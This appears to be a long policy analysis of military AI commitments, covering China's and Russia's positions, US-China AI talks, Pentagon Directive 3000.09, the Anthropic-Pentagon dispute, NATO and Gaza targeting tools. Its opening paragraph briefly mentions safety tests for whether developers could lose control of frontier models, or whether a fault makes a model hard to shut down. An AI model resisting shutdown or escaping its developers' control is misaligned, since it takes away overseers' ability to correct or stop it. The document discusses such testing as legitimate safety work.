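Safety tests for frontier models could matter more. The signatories of the Paris Call want to evaluate whether models help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether developers could lose control of them. A fault that makes a model hard to shut down would concern military users as much as civilian ones. If armies buy versions of the same models, they could benefit from civil testing, provided that companies share the results and do not retrain the military version in ways that make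 the results no longer apply.

The AI Act and the Political Declaration both cover testing, human oversight and bias. This overlap is not evidence that civil norms have already spread to the military, because the Pentagon principles behind the Declaration are a year older than the Commission's proposal for the Act.

A clearer sign of spillover would be a defence contract that required a drone's software to meet the AI Act's technical standards in a country that had not asked for such tests before. For now, such a contract could refer to only one published standard, which covers quality management.

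## What China and Russia have said and fielded

Supporters of the military commitments most want to influence China and Russia, but neither has endorsed the Political Declaration. China endorsed the document from the first REAIM summit, in 2023, but not the two that followed. The Dutch hosts of that summit did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. If other states' promises restrain these two countries, their forces should be forgoing or delaying some useful weapon for reasons beyond its price or technical faults.

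### China's position

In April 2018, Chinese diplomats told the CCW that China wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development or production. On the same day, as the analyst Elsa Kania pointed out at the time, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

China's definition makes the ban narrower still. In a paper from the same month, and again in a 2022 paper that separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, China lists five characteristics:

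- The weapon is lethal.
- It works without human control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills whatever the circumstances and whoever the target.
- It learns from its surroundings in ways that people did not expect.

A weapon apparently has to meet all five criteria to be banned, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off-switch. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five, and most of the autonomous weapons they do want, including loitering munitions that search for their own targets, would remain acceptable.

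China's general statements are more demanding. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it asked states to keep weapons under human control and asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. A government white paper on arms control took the same position in November 2025. Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, repeated both points at the A Coruña summit in February 2026, according to the ministry's summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

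Li also promised that China would stay out of an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent. In the same statement, he said China would "advance military intelligentization" (the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces) according to its security needs. These promises are compatible only if China's own build-up does not count as racing, and any government in an arms race could say it was only meeting its security needs.

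The ministry's summary does not explain why China declined to sign the A Coruña document. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, suggests several reasons, which Geopolitechs also summarises. Jin argues that the principles are vague and could lock in the West's technological lead, and that China is catching up quickly and needs to stay free to develop and deploy. Jin also says the document has too little binding force to be worth signing. That is hard to reconcile with the worry about freedom, since such a weak document would hardly limit what China could build.

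Jin also calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, as the Dutch defence minister did at the summit. Jin says the United States refused because it prefers to write rules within its own alliances. That explanation fits the Political Declaration better than the A Coruña document, which most NATO members signed without the United States.

### What Chinese forces buy and test

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their unclassified contracts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence companies and military research institutes were prominent among the winners, but many younger private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026),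 another CSET study, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI to combine sensor data, find targets and help commanders make decisions, among many other uses.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that can carry out combat-support missions by itself, using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also found a PLA tender from November 2024 for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones.

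That last test shows that a promise of human control may rule out very little. One person cannot examine 200 targets in the time an attack takes, but Chinese officials could still truthfully say that a human was in charge. Bode found the same problem in air defence systems.

None of this shows how much autonomy the PLA would give machines in a war. Tenders show what officers want, and parades and television programmes are partly propaganda. CSET's data excludes secret contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive weapons. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so outside observers have no combat record to study.

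The contracts also cannot show whether endorsing the first REAIM document slowed the PLA's purchases. Both CSET studies start in 2023, and China endorsed the document that February, so the studies cover almost no time before the endorsement. The document contained no request to buy less, so the purchases did not break a promise.

The PLA has its own reasons for caution. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found many defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI. The Communist Party also insists on controlling the army, which gives it a political reason to keep important decisions away from machines. If the PLA held back a weapon, these concerns would explain it at least as well as foreign commitments.

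### Russia

Russia's stated position allows for much less restraint. Its diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and they have repeatedly blocked steps towards a treaty at the CCW. They accept that people should keep control of weapons but want each state to decide the form of that control. They also argue that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators.

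In a 2019 working paper, Russia defined lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement by an operator. A drone that crashes into its target and explodes is arguably ordnance, so Russia could exclude the autonomous weapons it uses most from the definition. The words "without any involvement" exclude even more weapons, since a person has to launch a drone and launching it is a form of involvement.

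Russia has used AI-guided drones in Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that could search for and select targets by itself. Russian forces were using it around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. Its computer contained a processor from the American company Nvidia on a Chinese-made board. The agency has an interest in making Russian weapons look alarming. Its account of the hardware is fairly credible because it examined captured parts, but the parts can't be used to tell whether an operator approved a particular attack.

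Russia wants such software mainly because electronic jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that can recognise a tank can finish its attack after losing the link. Ukrainian forces have the same problem and have adopted similar software, even though Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña document. Jamming therefore pushed both armies towards autonomy, regardless of what their governments had endorsed. Russian forces also control some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control, but they chose it because it works despite jamming.

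Russia is a useful test of whether a norm can hold when a government thinks its war depends on a weapon. So far, the norm has not visibly affected what Russia fields. Moscow also hasn't felt a need to present its drones as exceptions to a rule, as some governments outside the landmine treaty do with their mines. Russia is a poorer test of whether states return each other's restraint, because Ukraine has shown little restraint in its own use of AI.

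### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

The best evidence that rivals can agree on limits comes from the United States and China. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the affirmation about nuclear weapons in their published summaries. Their officials had held a first formal discussion of AI in Geneva six months earlier but issued no joint statement.

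The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either side could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and the leaders did not agree on a way to check each other's systems. But both governments published the sentence, so each can quote it back to the other.

President Trump and China's leader agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's security studies centre in Beijing. They also created a Board of Trade to discuss "non-sensitive goods", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. That left advanced chips, AI and military technology for other talks.

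On 20 September, four days before Xi and Trump met in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of the two governments' economic and trade consultations.

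China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results of Xi's visit of 23 to 25 September in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item is an AI dialogue, due to meet in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to a separate paragraph, the two countries' armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

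The White House also announced the dialogue and the channel, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Washington might report an American AI agent accidentally breaking into a Chinese company's network, but it would be less likely to report a faulty targeting system, since that would reveal a weakness to a rival. A collision between two drones in the South China Sea could be reported through either the AI channel or the planned military one.

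Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, emphasise that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthrough, though analysts it cites thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair, since the channel might prevent a misunderstanding but does not commit either side to giving up a system.

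In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same article reports that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

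Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied during the interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

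A rule about any military decision would cover every drone attack. If the rule covered only major operations, such as starting a war or launching a missile barrage, a general could approve an operation and then send thousands of autonomous drones to find their own targets. "Involved" is also vague, because a person who launches a loitering munition is involved in the attack. Under the looser versions, the agreement would not rule out any autonomous weapon that either side is known to be developing.

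### How the accounts differ

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | The same |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| What to call the technology, September 2026 | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American choice |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved | No mention |

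Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting. It comes closest to Bessent's account in one sentence, where Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It attributes this call to Xi alone, does not describe it as an agreement, and does not mention armed forces. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September. Bessent may have heard more at the meeting, or he may have described a familiar Chinese phrase as an agreement about war.

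The dispute over terms is a reason to suspect the second. In September, the White House announced that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about this, replied only that China respected the American choice. The Chinese list of results still used "AI". The White House had apparently taken politeness as agreement. But there is no report that Beijing has contradicted Bessent, and his description is close to what Chinese diplomats have said for years.

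Neither China nor the United States has published a text of the Shenzhen understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the understanding that neither side had explained how it would work. Without a text, either country would find it hard to accuse the other of breaking the understanding, and third countries have even less to cite. Neither side has announced any means of verification. Verification would be difficult even with goodwill, because an inspector would have to learn how an army gives orders, which it guards more closely than most of its weapons.

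### Why the two powers agree

The agreement could have grown out of the wider commitments, and the case for this is strongest for its sentence on nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies Britain and France had made the same promise before their rival China did, and the first draft of the Political Declaration repeated it. But China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it had little reason to want a machine that could launch them quickly. The order of events alone cannot show whether the earlier promises persuaded China.

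The commitments' influence is harder to see in the Shenzhen understanding. China called for human control of weapons in 2021, two years before the Political Declaration. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. Each government was repeating its own policy, so crediting the commitments would mistake a selection effect for influence. Neither had endorsed the A Coruña document, which contains a similar principle.

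Each government's own self-interest better explains what they agreed to. No leader wants software to start a war between nuclear powers, whatever the other side has promised. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult. The same article quotes Trump as saying of that competition, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The agreement roughly fits Kreps's description, since it covered decisions that neither government wanted to hand to a machine and left out the weapons that both were building.

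Self-interest alone does not explain why the governments made these statements when they did. A state that would keep humans in charge anyway has no need to say so at a summit, unless it hopes to reassure its rival or get something in return. The statements offer weak reassurance because neither side gave up anything that a state with aggressive plans would want to keep.

Bargaining explains the timing and the setting. The official who announced a military understanding runs economic policy, and AI was on the same agenda as tariffs, fentanyl and pandas. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says that a fair relationship means "not seeking unilateral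 absolute advantage". Li had made a similar point about military AI in A Coruña. The setting let Beijing present itself as America's equal, and Trump gained what Bessent called one of the major achievements of his trip.

There is less evidence that either side made concessions in return for the other's promise. If China had promised human control in exchange for better access to chips, Washington should have relaxed its export controls. But the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that remained. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The understanding probably required so little of both sides that neither asked for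 much in exchange.

The talks bypassed the endorsing states. On 20 November, as Bessent described the agreement on television, American diplomats in Geneva were insisting on voluntary norms while the CCW's majority gave up its demand for a binding protocol. The United States or China could have proposed the Shenzhen principle there as a general rule, but no account of the conference mentions either doing so. China's behaviour also fits poorly with Li's call in A Coruña for the United Nations to play its part and for rules based on broad consensus.

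The understanding disappoints the endorsing states because they had no say in it, and Washington and Beijing can now answer critics by pointing to a promise that nobody else can read. It is also an opportunity, because the two governments stayed out of the A Coruña document but have now agreed to build channels for talking about accidents. A warning system without either of them would be of little use in the most dangerous crises. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI grew, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

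The military memorandum could therefore be more useful than the statement about human control, especially if it covers encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The wording of any written text they issue there could help show where its ideas came from. Terms used in REAIM, such as audit trails or incident reporting, would suggest that they came from the wider commitments, but another sentence about human control would not.

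## Whether the commitments slow deployment

China and Russia have kept developing AI weapons while other states promised to test and supervise theirs. Critics therefore ask whether the promises hold back only the states that keep them. Reviews and tests take time, and a rival that skips both can field its weapons sooner. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument in January 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that he called military AI a race and said moving too slowly was a bigger risk to the country than "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

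The argument that commitments slow deployment is most persuasive for weapons that need frequent updates. Drone makers in Ukraine have to change their software when the enemy finds a new way to jam their drones, and an army that spent three months checking each change would often be using outdated software. Soldiers would also have to keep doing dangerous jobs until the machines arrived. A rule can slow an army even when no weapon is rejected, if engineers avoid proposing weapons that would be hard to get approved.

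The objection that shared commitments slow deployment holds only if reviews cause a significant part of the delay and the commitments are the reason for the reviews. The United States is the best place to check, because it has published its review procedure and its auditors regularly study why weapons arrive late.

### Directive 3000.09

The American review is much older than the commitments. It comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, three weeks before the first version of the Political Declaration came out. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

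The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not cover cyberweapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. For other weapons, the procedure depends mainly on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is too general to count as a specific group.

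Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, and neither do some autonomous weapons that defend against equipment or use only non-lethal, non-physical force. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank chosen by an operator | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No | Local defence against equipment |
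| Supervised gun that does the same for an uncrewed ship | No | Defence of an uncrewed vessel against equipment |
| Device that automatically jams enemy drones | No | Non-lethal and uses no physical force |
| Gun that fires by itself at people attacking a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment |
| Drone that searches for and attacks tanks of one model | Yes | Selects its own targets |

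A weapon that needs senior review has to pass it twice. The first review comes before formal development. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must all approve. They check that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions;
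- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the developers have planned realistic tests and completed a preliminary legal review.

The second review comes before forces use the weapon in operations. In this review, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research, and the three officials check the test results, the operators' training, the controls and the final legal review.

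Engineers can do a lot of work before they need the first approval, because formal development starts only after a preliminary design review. They can also test a weapon and take it on exercises before they get the second. But the directive sets no deadline for either decision. An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the old approval covers. The objection about frequent updates therefore has some basis, although a small software fix would presumably not require a new review.

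In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements, which also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testing probably takes more time than getting the review's three signatures, but an army would need some of it even without the directive.

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet gone through the senior review, which was then almost seven years old. Supporters can argue that an unused procedure cannot have delayed a weapon, but the count would also be zero if the requirement had discouraged engineers from proposing autonomous weapons or led them to keep an operator in control to avoid needing approval.

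The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that American policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. If engineers believed those reports, the policy could have discouraged them from building weapons that it allows.

There is no public count of reviews since 2019, and the Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons. By law, the defense secretary must report to Congress each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons, and must notify it of any waiver. If Congress published the dates on which officials requested and gave each approval, outsiders could measure the delay.

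### Other causes of delay

American weapons arrive late for many reasons that have nothing to do with autonomy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its July 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* that the Pentagon "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget". Some of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes had postponed their milestones again. A year earlier, GAO reported that major programmes took an average of almost 12 years to deliver even a first usable version.

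A six-month review would lengthen a 12-year programme by about 4%, but it would lengthen the development of a cheap drone that takes a year by 50%. The small effect on big programmes therefore does not show that the commitments have little effect on deployment overall, because many AI weapons are meant to be cheap and quick to build.

The Replicator programme is a better comparison. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years, but reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an early Associated Press report, described immense technological and personnel challenges in buying and developing the drones.

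Counter-drone weapons also arrive slowly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wrote the guidance to reform historically lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding them. Most of these weapons should not need senior review, since supervised systems that protect a base from a drone attack are exempt, as are automatic jammers. The delays must therefore come mostly from other approvals.

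Officials at the Pentagon and four civilian agencies told GAO that the main challenges in buying AI included finding experts, protecting government data and intellectual property, slow purchasing methods, uncertain costs and early testing. Ethics review was not among the main challenges they identified. Their answers do not show how many months of delay each problem caused.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI more directly. The rules include six principles from a 2021 memo, and these principles mainly cover oversight, testing and monitoring. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, about how their teams applied the principles. According to NPR, most had taken at least initial steps, but four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor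 the system after deployment.

The four projects that did not match the principles continued, though some of the ten projects were still at an early stage. The director of the GAO review told NPR that the principles come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. The principles probably did not delay these four projects much.

The Pentagon division that helps teams apply the principles could hardly inspect every project. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled by February 2026, when the department counted 378 uses of AI. The shortage might cause delays, since officials told GAO that they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines. If so, filling the other seven posts might save more time than dropping the principles.

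### The American change of course in 2026

The United States has changed its priorities considerably since drafting the Political Declaration. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines and required every part of the department to become an "AI first" fighting force. It also changed the meaning of "responsible AI" to include using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications.

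President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It accuses previous administrations of imposing "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption, and claims that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. It orders the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and then review it every year.

Most of the memorandum's other orders address different obstacles by telling agencies to speed up purchasing, find more computing power, share data and models across secure networks, and hire and train more people. The administration evidently does not think reviewing autonomous weapons is the main reason the armed forces adopt AI slowly.

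NSPM-11 also keeps much of what the Political Declaration calls for. AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", agencies must test it, and commanders remain accountable for some of its effects. But the text never mentions the Declaration, and Trump could order a change to the review procedure in one sentence.

The order does not specify what the revision should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", but also for consistency with the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon could comply by clarifying a few definitions or by removing a stage of review.

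The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have issued one privately, but the law would then require it to explain the change to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. Meanwhile, engineers designing an autonomous weapon do not know what rules it will have to meet, and this uncertainty could itself cause delays.

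Revising the directive could even increase the number of reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Adopting this definition could bring some targeting software under the directive for the first time. Congress may also want to influence the revision, since a Senate panel approved its own proposals in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

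On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with the technology. This diagnosis is more consistent with the audits than with the objection that safety reviews slow deployment.

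Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to consult Congress on special purchasing powers by the end of December. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The announced plans do not remove the senior review, so the command's autonomous weapons will still need it unless the revised directive changes the rules.

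### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply AI can also limit what armed forces do with it. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon but did not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, and Anthropic refused in February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

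The Pentagon maintained that it did not plan to use Claude for either purpose, but it objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations the government could carry out. Its concern about depending on a supplier is reasonable, since commanders need to know before an operation that the supplier will not withdraw or disable a system during it.

Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. It also argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. It said that, as far as it knew, its two limits had not affected any government mission.

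If Anthropic was right about that, its limits had not yet slowed deployment, whereas the dispute forced agencies to replace software they were already using. But past missions are a poor guide to future ones, and the Pentagon was also considering weapons it might want later.

The terms of the dispute were not very precise either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". A contract that rules out "fully autonomous" weapons might or might not cover a supervised gun that shoots down missiles, and the two sides might not discover that they disagree until someone wants to use the gun.

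In June, the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy. Its memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling, restricting or significantly altering AI systems that forces depend on, unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can make exceptions for up to a year.

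The dispute provides little evidence about promises between states. The Political Declaration does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit went further than anything the US government had endorsed. Anthropic's point about reliability is closer to the commitments, because the existing directive would also require a Claude-powered weapon to pass realistic tests.

### Can safety rules save time?

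Supporters of the rules argue that soldiers will adopt a system sooner if they trust it. According to GAO, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI was based partly on the idea that trust would overcome hesitation and speed adoption. This was a plausible prediction, but not a measured result. The drone experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* gives it some indirect support, since soldiers might respond to evidence of accuracy as the civilians in that study did. But soldiers may also trust a machine too much once it has passed a test.

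How much testing slows deployment depends on when the tests happen as well as how many there are. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. It concluded that the Pentagon could acquire weapons faster by applying more of these practices. A fault found in an early version is usually cheap to fix, while one found in the final test can delay the whole programme. Repeated testing during development would fit well with the Political Declaration's measure on testing.

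Clear rules can also save time because programme managers know what evidence they will need. The directive provides a working group that can advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up in that review. A lack of settled rules can also cause problems. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that two documents setting out the duties of the Pentagon's AI office were still drafts in June 2024. The delay had left responsibilities unclear, and the department may have been missing some of AI's benefits as a result.

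But Directive 3000.09 is not very clear about its most important requirement, "appropriate" human judgment. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. A programme manager cannot be sure that a design allows enough human judgment until the senior officials decide. A stricter rule, such as requiring a person to approve every attack, would be easier to plan for but would exclude many weapons that the Pentagon wants.

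A serious accident can also cause delays. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries if it revised the directive quickly. His office published his warning against shortening tests, reducing safeguards or limiting commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He was also concerned that the United States could lose access to allied bases because of accidents.

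After a crewed American Osprey crashed off the Japanese coast in November 2023, killing all eight people on board, Japan asked the United States to suspend Osprey flights there. The United States soon grounded its Ospreys worldwide for about three months. An autonomous drone that killed Japanese civilians could provoke a stronger reaction, because Japan's government would have to explain why it had allowed the drone to fly from its territory.

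This does not show that reviews save time on average. A one-month review meant to prevent a three-month grounding would do so only if it cut the probability of the grounding by more than 33 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one review. The stronger reasons for the review are the deaths and the loss of US bases that it might prevent. The United States would rely on distant bases in other countries to fight China, so it has a particular reason to care what those countries think.

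### Joint operations with NATO allies

Differences between allies could also slow their forces down. NATO's six principles for military AI should not cause much friction by themselves, because the United States and its allies agreed to them in 2021. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

The commitments also did not stop NATO from buying AI quickly. In 2025, it bought a version of Maven, an American system that helps commanders analyse data and find targets. NATO reported that the purchase took six months from setting out the requirement and was among the fastest in its history. This one case suggests that such commitments do not necessarily slow adoption, though the speed of the purchase does not show how carefully NATO checked the software.

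The allies' commitments have since diverged, because most NATO members endorsed the A Coruña document and the United States did not. If an American system identifies a target and an American commander asks for a Dutch aircraft to attack it, the Dutch officers have to judge whether the attack is lawful, and may need to know what data the system used and how often it makes mistakes. If the Americans cannot tell them because the information is secret or belongs to a company, the officers must check the target themselves or refuse. The laws of war already required armies to verify their targets before the A Coruña document, but its call for audit trails gives the officers another reason to ask for this information.

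Allies have dealt with differences over weapons before. Many NATO members have joined the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States has not. The treaty allows its members to take part in operations with states that use these weapons, but members may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is entirely theirs. Commanders can therefore give different tasks to different forces. But such restrictions leave commanders with fewer options, as in Afghanistan, where national rules limited where some allied troops could go and what they could do.

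AI may be harder to keep out of joint operations than cluster munitions. A pilot knows whether an aircraft is carrying a cluster bomb, but an officer looking at a shared target list may not know which targets AI selected or how thoroughly another country's analysts checked them. An ally with stricter rules might have to check the entire list itself.

There is no well-documented case of different AI rules preventing a NATO operation, though armed forces would probably not publicize one. The risk of such a conflict depends partly on the revision of Directive 3000.09. If Washington drops tests that other members still require, those members may have to run them themselves before they connect to American systems. Allies could save time by agreeing on common tests and accepting one another's results.

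## Whether the commitments are applied unevenly

Accepting an ally's test results makes sense only if the ally takes its own rules seriously. Critics doubt that the states behind the military commitments do, and they make four complaints:

- Endorsing states do not follow their own promises.
- They excuse partners that have made no promises.
- Vague words such as "appropriate" let each state judge its own conduct.
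- Advanced military powers write rules that burden other states more than themselves.

Whether the complaints of uneven application are justified depends partly on which commitments the states using AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran had endorsed. A state cannot have broken a commitment it never made, though its partners may still have excused its conduct.

| State | REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Political Declaration | REAIM, Seoul, 2024 |
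|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | Yes, by 2025 | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, from late 2023 | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes, as its author | Yes |

In 2025, Israel told the United Nations that it had "recently endorsed" the Political Declaration, but gave no date. It had not endorsed either REAIM document, according to Ynetnews and Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive*. The U.S. State Department's November 2023 list of endorsing states includes neither Israel nor Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry dates its signature to 2023, according to Rubryka's *Ukraine dominates battlefield technology development and testing on global stage* (2024), so Ukraine must have joined soon after the list was published.

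### Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces used several digital tools to choose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) describes four, only some of which use AI. Together they estimate how many civilians are in an area, signal to soldiers when to attack, and help determine whether a person or building is a military target. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that all four rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

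The best known of Israel's AI targeting systems are Gospel and Lavender. Gospel combines drone footage, intercepted messages and other data to suggest militants' locations faster than human analysts could, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled a militant. Most public information about it comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Fortune (2024), which could not verify their account, reports that Lavender's list once held as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate.

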